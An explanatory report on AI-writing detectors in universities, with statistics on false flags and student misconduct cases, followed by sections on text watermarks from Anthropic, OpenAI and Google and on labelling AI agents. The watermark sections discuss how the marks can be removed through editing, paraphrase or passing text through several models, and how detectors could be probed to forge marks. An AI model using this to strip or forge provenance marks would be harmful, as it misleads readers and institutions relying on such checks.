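When AI writing is rare, most flags are wrong because nearly all the essays are human-written. An honest student's risk of being wrongly flagged is the same in every row, at 1% or 5% per essay.

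It therefore matters which essays a university checks. If a lecturer runs the software only on essays that already look odd, half of those essays may really be AI-written. But Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, writes that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, where many students submit work, and that Pangram can scan submissions there automatically. When the software scans everyone's work, the same detector is wrong in a larger share of the cases it flags.

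### A score is not the probability of guilt

People interpret Turnitin's percentage scores in different ways. A paramedic student at Australian Catholic University took a score of 84% to mean that AI had supposedly written 84% of the essay. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide for universities, describes such a score as the likelihood that someone used AI to prepare the paper. Under either interpretation, the score is not the probability that the student broke the rules.

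That probability depends partly on what the rules allow. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites research by the Higher Education Policy Institute suggesting that 94% of students use generative AI in assessed work. Many presumably use it in ways their course permits, so even a correctly flagged student may have broken no rules.

A plagiarism match is much easier to check than a detector score. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection software, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a copied paragraph has a source and a date that a hearing can examine. An accused student can compare the two passages, which isn't possible when the evidence is a detector's percentage.

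The usual standard of proof does little to protect honest students from a mistaken score. According to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probability, meaning whether misconduct is more likely than not. In the opening example, a flag alone would meet that standard even at a 5% false-positive rate, because two-thirds of flagged essays are AI-written. A panel that upheld every flag would punish 450 students for essays they had written themselves.

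At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who never uses AI has a 33% chance of at least one false flag over 40 assignments, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because detectors react to writing style, so a smaller group of students is likely to be falsely flagged repeatedly.

### Students who challenged the finding

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it zero and reported Newby, saying that the essay didn't sound like him or any other college student. Newby's parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi still ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

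Newby sued, and in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial court annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record. The judge faulted Adelphi for ignoring the two contrary detector results, not letting Newby bring an adviser, and having the same official make the decision and rule on the appeal. The professor had also emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own view. The judge thought this undermined the accusation, though the email doesn't plainly withdraw it. The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector was accurate.

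The arithmetic shows why contrary results deserve attention. Evidence changes the odds that AI wrote an essay according to a simple rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this result if AI wrote it ÷ chance of this result if a person did)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-generated by 90, so a starting probability of 10% rises to 91%. If two more detectors are equally good, make independent errors and don't flag the essay, the probability falls back to about 9%. Real detectors share weaknesses, and the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* warns that free ones can be poor. Two negative results from free detectors should therefore lower the probability by less than this, but they should still lower it.

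Haishan Yang, whom the University of Minnesota had expelled over a doctoral exam, lost a similar lawsuit in October 2025. According to Steptoe, the professor relied on answers that didn't match Yang's earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered, rather than on a detector. The court dismissed the case because Yang had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

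The two courts mainly reviewed procedure, so neither result shows who used AI. A court can rule against a university for accusing a student unfairly even if the student did use AI, and it can uphold a careful decision that reached the wrong conclusion.

The OIA's decisions follow the same pattern. It published six anonymous summaries in July 2025. The table shows five of them, which appear under the title *AI and academic misconduct*.

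| Student | What the university relied on | How the complaint ended |
|---|---|---|
| Student with autism | Detector report, comparison with the student's other essays | Upheld; the university reconsidered and found no misconduct |
| International student who had used Grammarly | Turnitin flag, then a late oral examination | Upheld; the OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| International student who had looked up synonyms | Turnitin flag, oral examination | Partly upheld; a separate finding of collusion stood |
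| Postgraduate with false references | Turnitin flag, the references | Settled; the university agreed to reconsider |
| Student who admitted undeclared AI use | The admission, draft notes, written and oral responses | Rejected; the mark of zero stood |

In the first case, the panel had considered the essay itself, not only the software's report. The OIA still upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly weighed the student's planning notes and had used other essays as evidence without showing them to the student. The student also pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work.

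In the synonyms case, the student told examiners that they had searched Google for alternative words because English was not their first language. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the full transcript and found no such admission. The university had also never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

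The false references were better evidence than any detector score, because anyone can check whether a book exists. But the student supplied the real sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why this evidence had not persuaded it.

In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) uses these decisions to argue that detection treats international students unfairly. Two of the five summaries identify the student as international, which is consistent with this argument. But the OIA chose the cases to illustrate its principles, so they can't show how common such treatment is.

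Challenging a finding can also be expensive and public. According to Newsday, Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs to overturn a penalty that amounted to a workshop. The family feared that a second accusation would lead to expulsion. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a student can't sue the University of Michigan under a pseudonym. Students can sometimes overturn a finding through the university's own appeal process, though. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

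### How many accusations fail?

Some of the few institutional figures come from Australian Catholic University (ACU). *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU calls those figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

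Some guilty students probably had their cases dismissed for lack of evidence, and some honest ones may have accepted a penalty to end the process, so a dismissal rate of a quarter does not mean that a quarter of the accused students were innocent. The rate also covers every kind of misconduct.

ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, suggest that staff regularly relied on the report alone. When the paramedic student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Turnitin's guidance warns against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student.

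Accusations harmed students who were later cleared. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for Australian Catholic University (ACU) to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was partly why she missed out on a graduate job. ACU staff asked some students for handwritten notes and even their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes newer research on the emotional effect of formal investigations of all kinds, not only those about AI.

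Elsewhere, the figures on detector use are indirect. In a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, which Newsday cites, 73% of professors had dealt with integrity problems involving students' use of AI. The survey figure doesn't measure how many professors use detectors, but Newsday reports that professors at many colleges use them.

The *Casework note* from the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, reports that complaints about AI remain few even though universities report more cases. It suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light or educational. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that universities are getting the decisions right.

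### Switching the detector off, or keeping it

ACU stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that the university had known of problems for more than a year. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, lists concerns that the tool was unreliable, missed AI text and showed students little of how it reached its results. So ACU doubted the tool's ability to catch cheating as well as its accuracy when it flagged honest students.

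Newsday reports that a growing number of American colleges have banned AI detectors. Others defend them, including Adelphi, which told the court that Turnitin was reliable and accurate, and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of full-time teaching experience.

The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector. It tells students that free online detectors use different methods, and that many of them falsely report AI in human work to sell "humaniser" tools. Melbourne also says that Turnitin often detects text from those tools. That claim is hard to check independently because Turnitin has declined to make its service available for testing. At least one humaniser has evaded two other detectors, Pangram and GPTZero.

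Students can face a formal misconduct hearing over a flag from a detector that staff themselves don't trust. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, published one student's account of a hearing that lasted about five minutes. The student was asked only whether they could think of a reason for the flag, and a member of staff then conceded that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

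### The cost of not checking

Doing nothing harms honest students too. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE heard from more than 300 students and staff in research reported in *Making AI work for students* (2026). Some students felt pressure to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade. They were also frustrated that universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. If a classmate gets a better mark for an essay that took ten minutes with AI, the honest student is at a disadvantage for scholarships and jobs that depend on grades.

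In the opening example, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 90 others, a ratio of ten to one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The detector's ratio matches Blackstone's exactly, but at a 5% false-positive rate it would fall to two to one. Few people would apply a maxim about criminal punishment when the penalty is a compulsory workshop, but it is more apt when the penalty is expulsion.

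The better defence of detectors is that lecturers will form suspicions without them. Most people do little better than chance at recognising AI text, whereas the leading commercial detectors rarely flag text written without AI. A lecturer's hunch has no published error rate and can be just as unfair to unusual writers. The OIA asks universities to consider whether assumptions about AI could be biased against students with disabilities or a different first language, and this question applies to lecturers' assumptions as much as to software.

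Some lecturers will be much better judges than average, particularly if they know their students' work or often use chatbots themselves. The Minnesota professor had earlier writing to compare, which a detector normally lacks. Combining a lecturer's judgment with a detector score would be most useful if the lecturer read the essay before seeing the score. A lecturer who has already seen "100%" is likely to find the prose suspicious, so their judgment would not be independent of the detector's.

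Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a lead, not as proof. A second, independent check can prevent many wrong findings. Suppose a follow-up interview clears 80% of honest students and mistakenly clears 20% of dishonest ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the number of wrongly flagged students falls from 450 to 90, the number of correctly flagged students falls from 900 to 720, and the share of findings that are wrong falls from a third to 11%.

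### Drafts and conversations

The outcome then depends on how well the university investigates. Universities mostly follow up by examining how the student wrote the essay and by discussing it with the student.

Notes, outlines and saved versions show how an essay developed. The OIA advises universities to ask for them explicitly. It also says that a university using file metadata, such as edit times, should explain what it thinks the data shows and let the student respond. In the synonyms case, the university had committed in its procedures to looking at drafts, but the panel never did.

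Drafts are better evidence of innocence than of guilt. If a file grew over three weeks and contains sentences the student wrote and later abandoned, a chatbot is unlikely to have produced the essay in one go. Missing drafts are weak evidence of cheating, because many people write quickly, keep no notes or use a program that saves only the latest version. Existing drafts don't prove innocence, since a determined cheat could ask a chatbot for a rough draft and two revisions.

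Goldbach would make the process part of the grade, so students expect to show how they developed their work and defend it. This is fairer than asking for evidence months later, when the student may have deleted it, but it gives lecturers more to read.

An oral examination, or viva, tests whether the student understands the essay. In the Grammarly case, the OIA found that the university had asked about the subject but never about how the student had worked, and had not shown the student its evidence beforehand. A student who wrote an essay honestly can still explain it badly months later, and this student said that too much time had passed since submission to remember it well.

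Vivas can also disadvantage the students whom detectors are most likely to wrongly flag. Newby has language and auditory processing disorders. The student with autism in the OIA's first case had anxiety and had recently been bereaved, and could not attend the disciplinary panel. For students like these, a written explanation with drafts may be a fairer test than an interview.

### Changing what students are asked to do

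In November 2026 the Office for Students urged universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). It wants assessments that validly test what students know. According to McVitty's (2026) summary in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, the research behind the guidance treats reliance on detection as a dead end, whether for deterring students or for catching them afterwards.

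Instructors who supervise an exam don't have to estimate who wrote the answers. For that reason, some American professors have returned to handwritten work in class, and others use oral exams. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that an AI tool can now run oral exams and ask follow-up questions in real time.

However, an exam can't easily test whether somebody can research a question for a month and write 8,000 words about it. The University of Sydney has tried to avoid choosing between the two. Under its "two-lane" system, lecturers allow AI in some assessments and not in others. *False flags and broken trust*, from the same university, describes a new assessment framework the university was then introducing. Danny Liu, who helped develop the two-lane approach, told the ABC that the aim is to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating.

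Redesigning courses takes money and time. Britt Paris of the American Association of University Professors told Newsday that many part-time lecturers earn about $2,000 per class and have seen their workloads rise dramatically as they redesign courses and spend longer on marking. McVitty says English universities are attempting redesign without a roadmap or much money. Using a detector is far cheaper, which probably explains its appeal better than its accuracy does.

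### Setting the error rate locally

Universities that keep detectors could control the errors themselves instead of relying on a company's figure. A university could run the detector on a set of its own students' essays from before ChatGPT, which language models almost certainly didn't write. For each new essay it would calculate

p = (1 + number of old essays that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of old essays)

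If a university has 999 old essays and four score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, because the new essay is counted too. An honest student whose essay resembles the old ones has at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value that low. The university would not need to know how the detector works.

That controls the risk for one essay. To control the share of accusations that are wrong, the university could use a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It ranks the essays from the lowest p to the highest and finds the last one whose p is no greater than

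(rank × target share) ÷ number of essays

The method then flags that essay and every essay ranked above it. With 200 essays and a target of 5%, a single suspicious essay would need a p of 0.025% or lower, while 20 suspicious essays could each have a p of up to 0.5%. Unlike a fixed threshold, the method therefore requires stronger evidence when AI writing seems rare.

A reliable accusation also takes a lot of data. No essay can have a p below 1 ÷ (1 + number of old essays), so flagging a single essay out of 200 would require at least 3,999 old ones. Most departments probably don't have that many on comparable topics. With 199 old essays, the procedure could flag a group of 20 if each scored higher than every old essay, but it could not flag one student alone, however high the score.

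The guarantee holds on average, and only if new human essays resemble the old ones. It does not protect an individual student whose style is unlike that of past students. Students' writing may also be changing as they read more AI prose, and the old essays can't reflect that.

### What a watermark would add

A watermark detector would remove part of the statistical problem, because the provider largely knows its false-positive rate in advance. Unless someone forged the watermark, a positive result is good evidence that a particular company's model was involved. But the model may have corrected the essay rather than written it.

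Suppose again that a chatbot wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 essays, and that 2,000 other students wrote their own and asked the same chatbot to improve the English. The detector flags 80% of the chatbot-written essays, 30% of the edited ones, which keep more of the students' own words, and almost none of the rest. Nearly all of the about 1,400 flagged essays contain chatbot text, but 600 of them, or 43%, belong to students who wrote their own essays.

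A student's choice of tool may determine whether a corrected essay carries a mark identifying it as AI-generated. EU law exempts standard corrections from its marking requirement, so a grammar checker may leave no mark, while a general chatbot may mark everything it returns. Two students who got the same help could then get opposite results when their essays are checked for a mark.

A watermark could settle some disputes over whether a student used a tool. At Adelphi, the professor said Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby said he had mentioned only a tutor's help with grammar. A watermark from Grammarly would have supported the professor's account. It would not have shown that Newby broke a rule or that anyone else had written the argument. In the OIA's Grammarly case, a watermark would have added nothing, because the student had already admitted using the program and thought it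 was allowed.

A negative result wouldn't clear a student either. Students who plan to cheat have a reason to paraphrase the output or use a model that adds no watermark, while those who think they are following the rules don't. Universities that act on watermarks may therefore accuse a disproportionate number of students who only wanted their grammar checked, unless instructors state in advance which kinds of help each assignment allows.

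## Who can check the watermarks that AI companies now put in text?

A university that suspected Claude had written an essay would have to ask Anthropic for access to its watermark detector. Educational organisations are eligible, as are regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Individual students are not, so they could not run the same check to prepare a defence. OpenAI also limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, although both companies let anyone check whether their tools produced an image.

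### From withholding to marking

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had debated the project internally for about two years and had the watermark ready for about a year. One insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI publicly gave two main reasons for caution, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. People could get round the watermark, and it could harm writers whose first language isn't English. Nemecek and colleagues add a third concern OpenAI raised at the time, that even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags when a detector checks enough text. OpenAI also had a commercial reason. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its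 users could get caught* reports that some ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks.

OpenAI's stated reasons had merit, even though it also had a commercial one. Its own tests later showed that editing quickly weakens its watermark. People who rely on ChatGPT to write in a second language would also submit more watermarked text than people who don't, even if the detector never made a mistake.

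Google began marking Gemini's text in 2024, but few competitors followed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* still listed OpenAI's text watermark as unshipped research and found no text watermark at several other developers. A company risks losing customers if it marks its text and its competitors don't. The EU rule reduced that risk by applying to all of them at about the same time, which probably explains why two of Google's main rivals adopted text watermarks within two months of each other.

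Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. It is on by default, users can't turn it off, and it applies worldwide because the company doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It also covers Claude when customers use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In November, Anthropic still listed four older models without a text watermark, but by 3 December all 19 models on its list had one. Text those four wrote earlier remains unmarked.

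OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. Rijo reports that it covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for users in the EU on every subscription plan. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its developer interface can turn it on in any country, but for them it is off by default.

This design leaves two gaps. Somebody in New York can generate an article with ChatGPT and post it on a site that Parisians read, and the article will carry no mark. An operator of fake review sites who uses the developer interface has no reason to opt in. Anthropic's approach avoids both, but it also marks the text of people in countries that never adopted such a rule.

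Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published some detection rates. The rates for psychology texts are about 80% for 200-token passages and about 95% for 400-token passages. Psychology is a favourable subject because most of its claims can be phrased in many ways. OpenAI says the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. It also says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID's text watermark, but Rijo notes that the documents give no figures for that comparison.

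It is uncertain whether other large companies, such as Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, watermark text from their own models. Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code, according to Information Age, and InfoQ (2026) describes Meta's marks on images, audio and video. Microsoft's cloud customers do receive marked text when they use Claude.

| Company | Text that carries its watermark | Who can check it |
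|---|---|---|
| Google | Most of its AI-generated text, including Gemini's | No public tool |
| Anthropic | All 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations that apply |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; developers' output if they opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

### What a result means

Anthropic says a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, perhaps just as an editor. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

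OpenAI's tool checks only for OpenAI's mark, and its result includes no information about the user or the conversation. Google's published detector works on text that developers have marked with their own keys, and it can also return "uncertain".

The EU exempts standard editing from the marking duty. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude marks proofread text anyway, while a publisher can run a wholly AI-written article without a label. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the watermark exists only in words Claude chooses, so if Claude corrects six commas in a letter, there is almost nothing to detect. This partly answers the objection, which is stronger for translation, also exempt under EU rules. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a novelist who has Claude translate a book gets a fully marked text.

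### Why anyone can check a picture but not a paragraph

It is harder to let the public check text watermarks than Content Credentials, partly because a text detector normally needs the same secret key that embeds the watermark, and anybody with that key could forge the mark. Anybody can verify the signature on a Content Credential with a public key that can't be used to forge signatures, so Anthropic can offer a free public checker for files.

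But a company can keep the key on its own server and return only the result of a check. OpenAI already lets the public check images for a SynthID watermark, which also depends on a secret. The remaining difference between text and images is mostly the risk of errors. OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web. At OpenAI's target false positive rate of 1%, a public detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human-written texts checked, and some of those flags would be used in disciplinary hearings.

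Forgery is another reason to limit access to detectors. A forger with unlimited access can keep adjusting a text until the detector finds a watermark in it, and someone trying to remove a watermark could keep adjusting the text until the detector no longer finds one.

These are good reasons to be careful, but a public checker that accepts only long passages could still be useful to somebody checking a long article. Suppose OpenAI cut its false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If the signal grows with the square root of the length, a detector that catches 95% of 400-token passages at the old rate would catch about 97% of 800-token passages (roughly 600 words) at the new one. It would catch fewer if the text were factual or edited, and the forgery problem would remain.

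Anthropic credits a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, as the origin of this family of watermarks. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools, according to Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, reads the EU's code as eventually requiring free checks for every EU citizen. The code does treat restrictions on access as temporary, but it sets no accuracy level at which they must end.

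### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Google's watermark had attracted little attention in two years, but Anthropic's caused an uproar within days. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the plan on 12 August, based on a help page, two days before Anthropic published a detailed explanation.

Nemecek and colleagues sort the complaints, which came from online discussions with thousands of participants, into four claims:

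1. The watermark makes Claude's output worse, especially code.
2. It secretly contains identifying information.
3. It is easy to remove and therefore useless.
4. It is impossible to remove and therefore inescapable.

The last two can't both be true, and the experiments on editing and paraphrasing contradict the extreme form of each.

A version of the first claim appears in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. It describes the basic criticism as a loss of precision, because a model should choose whichever word fits best. But chatbots pick at random among plausible words even without a watermark.

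Other people worried less about quality than about being judged. The title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame. Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* that users who rely on Claude for editing, translation or formatting feared that others would take the mark as proof that Claude had written everything. Anthropic replied that a mark shows that Claude processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. This is accurate, but it will help only if the person reading the detection result knows it.

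Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to press reports that Nemecek and colleagues cite. They give no number, so it's hard to say whether the protest cost Anthropic much. Others looked for ways to remove the mark. Within a week, one tool on the code-sharing site GitHub got more than 10,000 stars (similar to bookmarks), although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

A tool that only deletes invisible characters would have no effect on Claude's watermark, which doesn't use any. The suspicion that it did had some basis, because in 2025 people found invisible Unicode characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said they were a by-product of training.

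### Claims that outsiders can't test

Nemecek and colleagues argue that neither side can prove its case about the watermark in Claude. Researchers have been able to test the published SynthID-Text method since 2024, and Nemecek and colleagues found little or no loss of quality from it in their experiments. But Anthropic uses "a version of" that method, with settings it has not published. Results from open models therefore make the company's assurances plausible but do not confirm them.

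Outsiders can test one of Anthropic's assurances on Claude itself. The company says that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and anyone can check this by inspecting the output character by character and reading the token count. So far the assurance has held up.

Whether the watermark affects quality is harder to check, because that requires pairs of answers from the same Claude model, with and without the watermark, and only Anthropic can produce them. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic could do so by changing little more than a setting, so they regard the lack of evidence as the company's choice. Anthropic says its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but the outside evidence it relies on is Google's results for Gemini.

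Even paired answers would not show whether the watermark can identify people. Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, and the published method contains no such information either. But a company could give each customer a different secret key and identify who generated a text by checking which key matched. The text would look the same as if all customers shared one key, and outsiders could not test which arrangement the company used.

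Such tracing would probably be possible for longer texts. If a company tried a million customer keys on one passage with a 1% false-positive rate, about 10,000 would match by chance. To keep the risk of any false match at 1%, it would have to accept only matches that occur by chance once in 100 million tries. To still catch 95% of marked passages, the detector would need about 3.3 times as much text. It is therefore reasonable to fear that companies could do this, though there is no evidence that any of them does.

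Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements:

1. **Matched outputs and scores.** Companies should release answers with and without the watermark, and offer a detector that reports its score and the threshold for a positive result.
2. **Settings.** They should disclose how strong the watermark is, whether it switches off for predictable text, and how much output that affects.
3. **Audits.** An accredited body should inspect how companies manage their keys. People should also be able to dispute a result without relying only on the company that produced it.
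4. **A shared test protocol.** Existing benchmarks use different passage lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, so their results aren't comparable. Companies should report results separately for each language and type of content.
5. **A common interface.** People should be able to submit a text once and get a scored answer from each company's detector.

A company could meet the first two on its own. The others need institutions that don't yet exist, although the AI Act lets the Commission make common rules on marking and detection if the code proves inadequate.

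Companies might switch the watermark off for predictable text, since doing so protects code from errors. Nemecek and colleagues worry that companies could do this without saying so and fail to meet their legal duty. Source code is the main example, and the Commission's guidelines exclude it from that duty, but the concern still applies to short factual answers and other constrained formats.

Since the paper appeared in September, the companies have taken some steps toward meeting its requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outsiders run their detectors, so approved researchers could measure how editing affects the real systems. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source and add detail to its technical report. It is starting in one region, which it says gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Neither company has announced an outside audit of its keys. OpenAI's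 tool does not meet the first requirement because it gives a yes-or-no verdict.

The best objection to the five requirements is that a detector that reports scores would help people forge or remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving scores only to accredited parties, which seems a sensible compromise. Publishing the settings carries less risk, because successful attacks don't depend on knowing them.

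### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and the company that trained it can't control how other people generate text with it. Google has released SynthID-Text as free software in a widely used library for running such models. The software acts on the model's raw scores before it chooses each token. Whoever runs the model decides whether to include that step, so a spammer can leave it out and generate text without a watermark.

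Companies that offer an open model as a commercial service in the EU have more reason to include a watermark, but checking for one is harder when many companies host the same model. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies hosting the same model, such as one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If each company has its own key, somebody who finds a suspicious post would have to check it with a hundred separate detectors.

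Checking a post with all hundred detectors also increases the chance of a false positive. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and the errors are independent, at least one will flag a human-written post 63% of the time. Lowering that overall rate to 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per detector. Each detector would then need about 1.8 times as much text to catch 95% of marked passages, and many posts are already too short.

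If the hosts shared one key, any of them could forge the mark, and a single leak would compromise it for everyone. A public-key text watermark would avoid this, though the signature-based scheme tested in *VOW* made the prose much less fluent. A common interface to separate detectors is more practical, and the EU's code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027. The interface won't help with text from hosts that haven't signed the code or that don't mark anything.

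### Text that passes through several models

Suppose a marketing agency in the EU drafts an article with ChatGPT and asks Claude to polish it. If Claude replaces one word in ten and copies the rest, the average signal per token from Claude's watermark falls to about a tenth of normal, and Anthropic's detector would need about a hundred times as much text. The edits also weaken OpenAI's watermark, textGrain. If it is as sensitive to editing as SynthID-Text, OpenAI's detector would need nearly three times as much text. Both detectors could easily return a negative result even though AI wrote the whole article.

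If the agency then has Gemini translate the article, Google's model chooses every word of the translation. The first two marks will probably disappear, and the public has no tool for checking the third.

A document created by Claude can carry a signed credential naming Anthropic while text pasted into it carries OpenAI's watermark. Both can be accurate, because the credential describes the file and the watermark describes the text. A checker that reads only one will give an incomplete answer.

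Detectors would be more useful here if they reported scores instead of verdicts. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's detectors each put the polished article 1.8 standard deviations above what chance would produce, neither result would reach the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-positive rate, and two yes-or-no tools would both return "no". With the scores, someone who had decided beforehand to test for those two companies could add them and divide by the square root of two, which gives about 2.55. That would be enough to conclude that at least one of the two companies' models was probably involved.

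## Do AI agents that act through text need more than content labels?

A watermark detector can show that a particular company's model probably chose some of the words in a text. Someone deciding whether to fill an order or accept a code change usually needs to know other things, such as who sent it and whether the sender had permission. This matters more as companies release *AI agents*, systems that take actions such as sending messages, submitting code or placing orders with little step-by-step direction. Labels and watermarks provide only a small part of the information people need when dealing with an agent, and the tools that could provide the rest are mostly drafts or pilots.

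### Text that does something

A newspaper article has an effect only when somebody reads it, but some texts carry out an action themselves. An email that accepts an offer can conclude a contract, and a command can delete a folder. Code submitted to a software project runs on other people's computers once a maintainer accepts it. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed in the 1950s that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one, and an order for goods works in much the same way.

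Labels protect readers from being deceived about who or what wrote a text. But an agent that acts through text can do harm without deceiving anybody. If it runs a command that deletes the wrong folder, labeling the command as AI-written doesn't restore the files.

Suppose a restaurant has an agent that tracks its stock and emails suppliers. The agent misreads the stock list and writes to a flour merchant: "Please deliver 400 kg of bread flour on Thursday and charge our account." The restaurant normally buys 40 kg. The merchant has four questions.

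| What the merchant needs to know | What a text watermark shows | What could answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | That a model probably chose some of the words, if the text is long enough | A notice in the email |
| For whom does it act? | Nothing | An identifier linking the agent to the restaurant |
| Did the restaurant permit this order? | Nothing | A signed permission with limits |
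| Who pays for a mistake? | Nothing | Contract law, with logs as evidence |

The email is far shorter than the 200 tokens at which the EU's code starts to require a watermark, but a watermark on a longer email would help little more. The text would carry the same mark whether the agent sent the order by itself, the chef dictated it and asked a chatbot running the same model to make it polite, or a fraudster used that model to write it. As Delbianco and colleagues point out, a positive result doesn't establish who submitted, edited or endorsed a text.

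Email already has a standard, called DKIM, that gives the merchant more information than a content label does. The sender's mail system signs outgoing messages, so the merchant's system can check that the order came from the restaurant's domain and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature doesn't show whether the chef or the agent sent the order, or how much the agent was allowed to spend.

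### Duties to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists four conditions for this duty. The product must be an AI system, hold a genuine two-way exchange, communicate with people, and do so directly rather than through a human intermediary. The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, or to systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The voluntary code doesn't cover this duty, so providers choose how to inform people.

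The European Commission accepts a spoken statement at the start of a call or an AI label at the top of an agent's email as disclosure, but it rejects a watermark or metadata used alone because the person wouldn't notice it. It also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, and vague words such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first contact is usually enough, though AI companions and financial advice are likely to need reminders.

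California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It bans using an automated online account to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability, and the law imposes no duty on people who run bots without intending to mislead anyone.

Newer American laws don't require proof of such intent. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with AI if the consumer clearly asks. Maine requires a notice if a chatbot used in commerce could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Their operators must give a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and must remind users they know to be minors at least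 every three hours that they are talking to AI. New York requires reminders every three hours for all users of companion chatbots.

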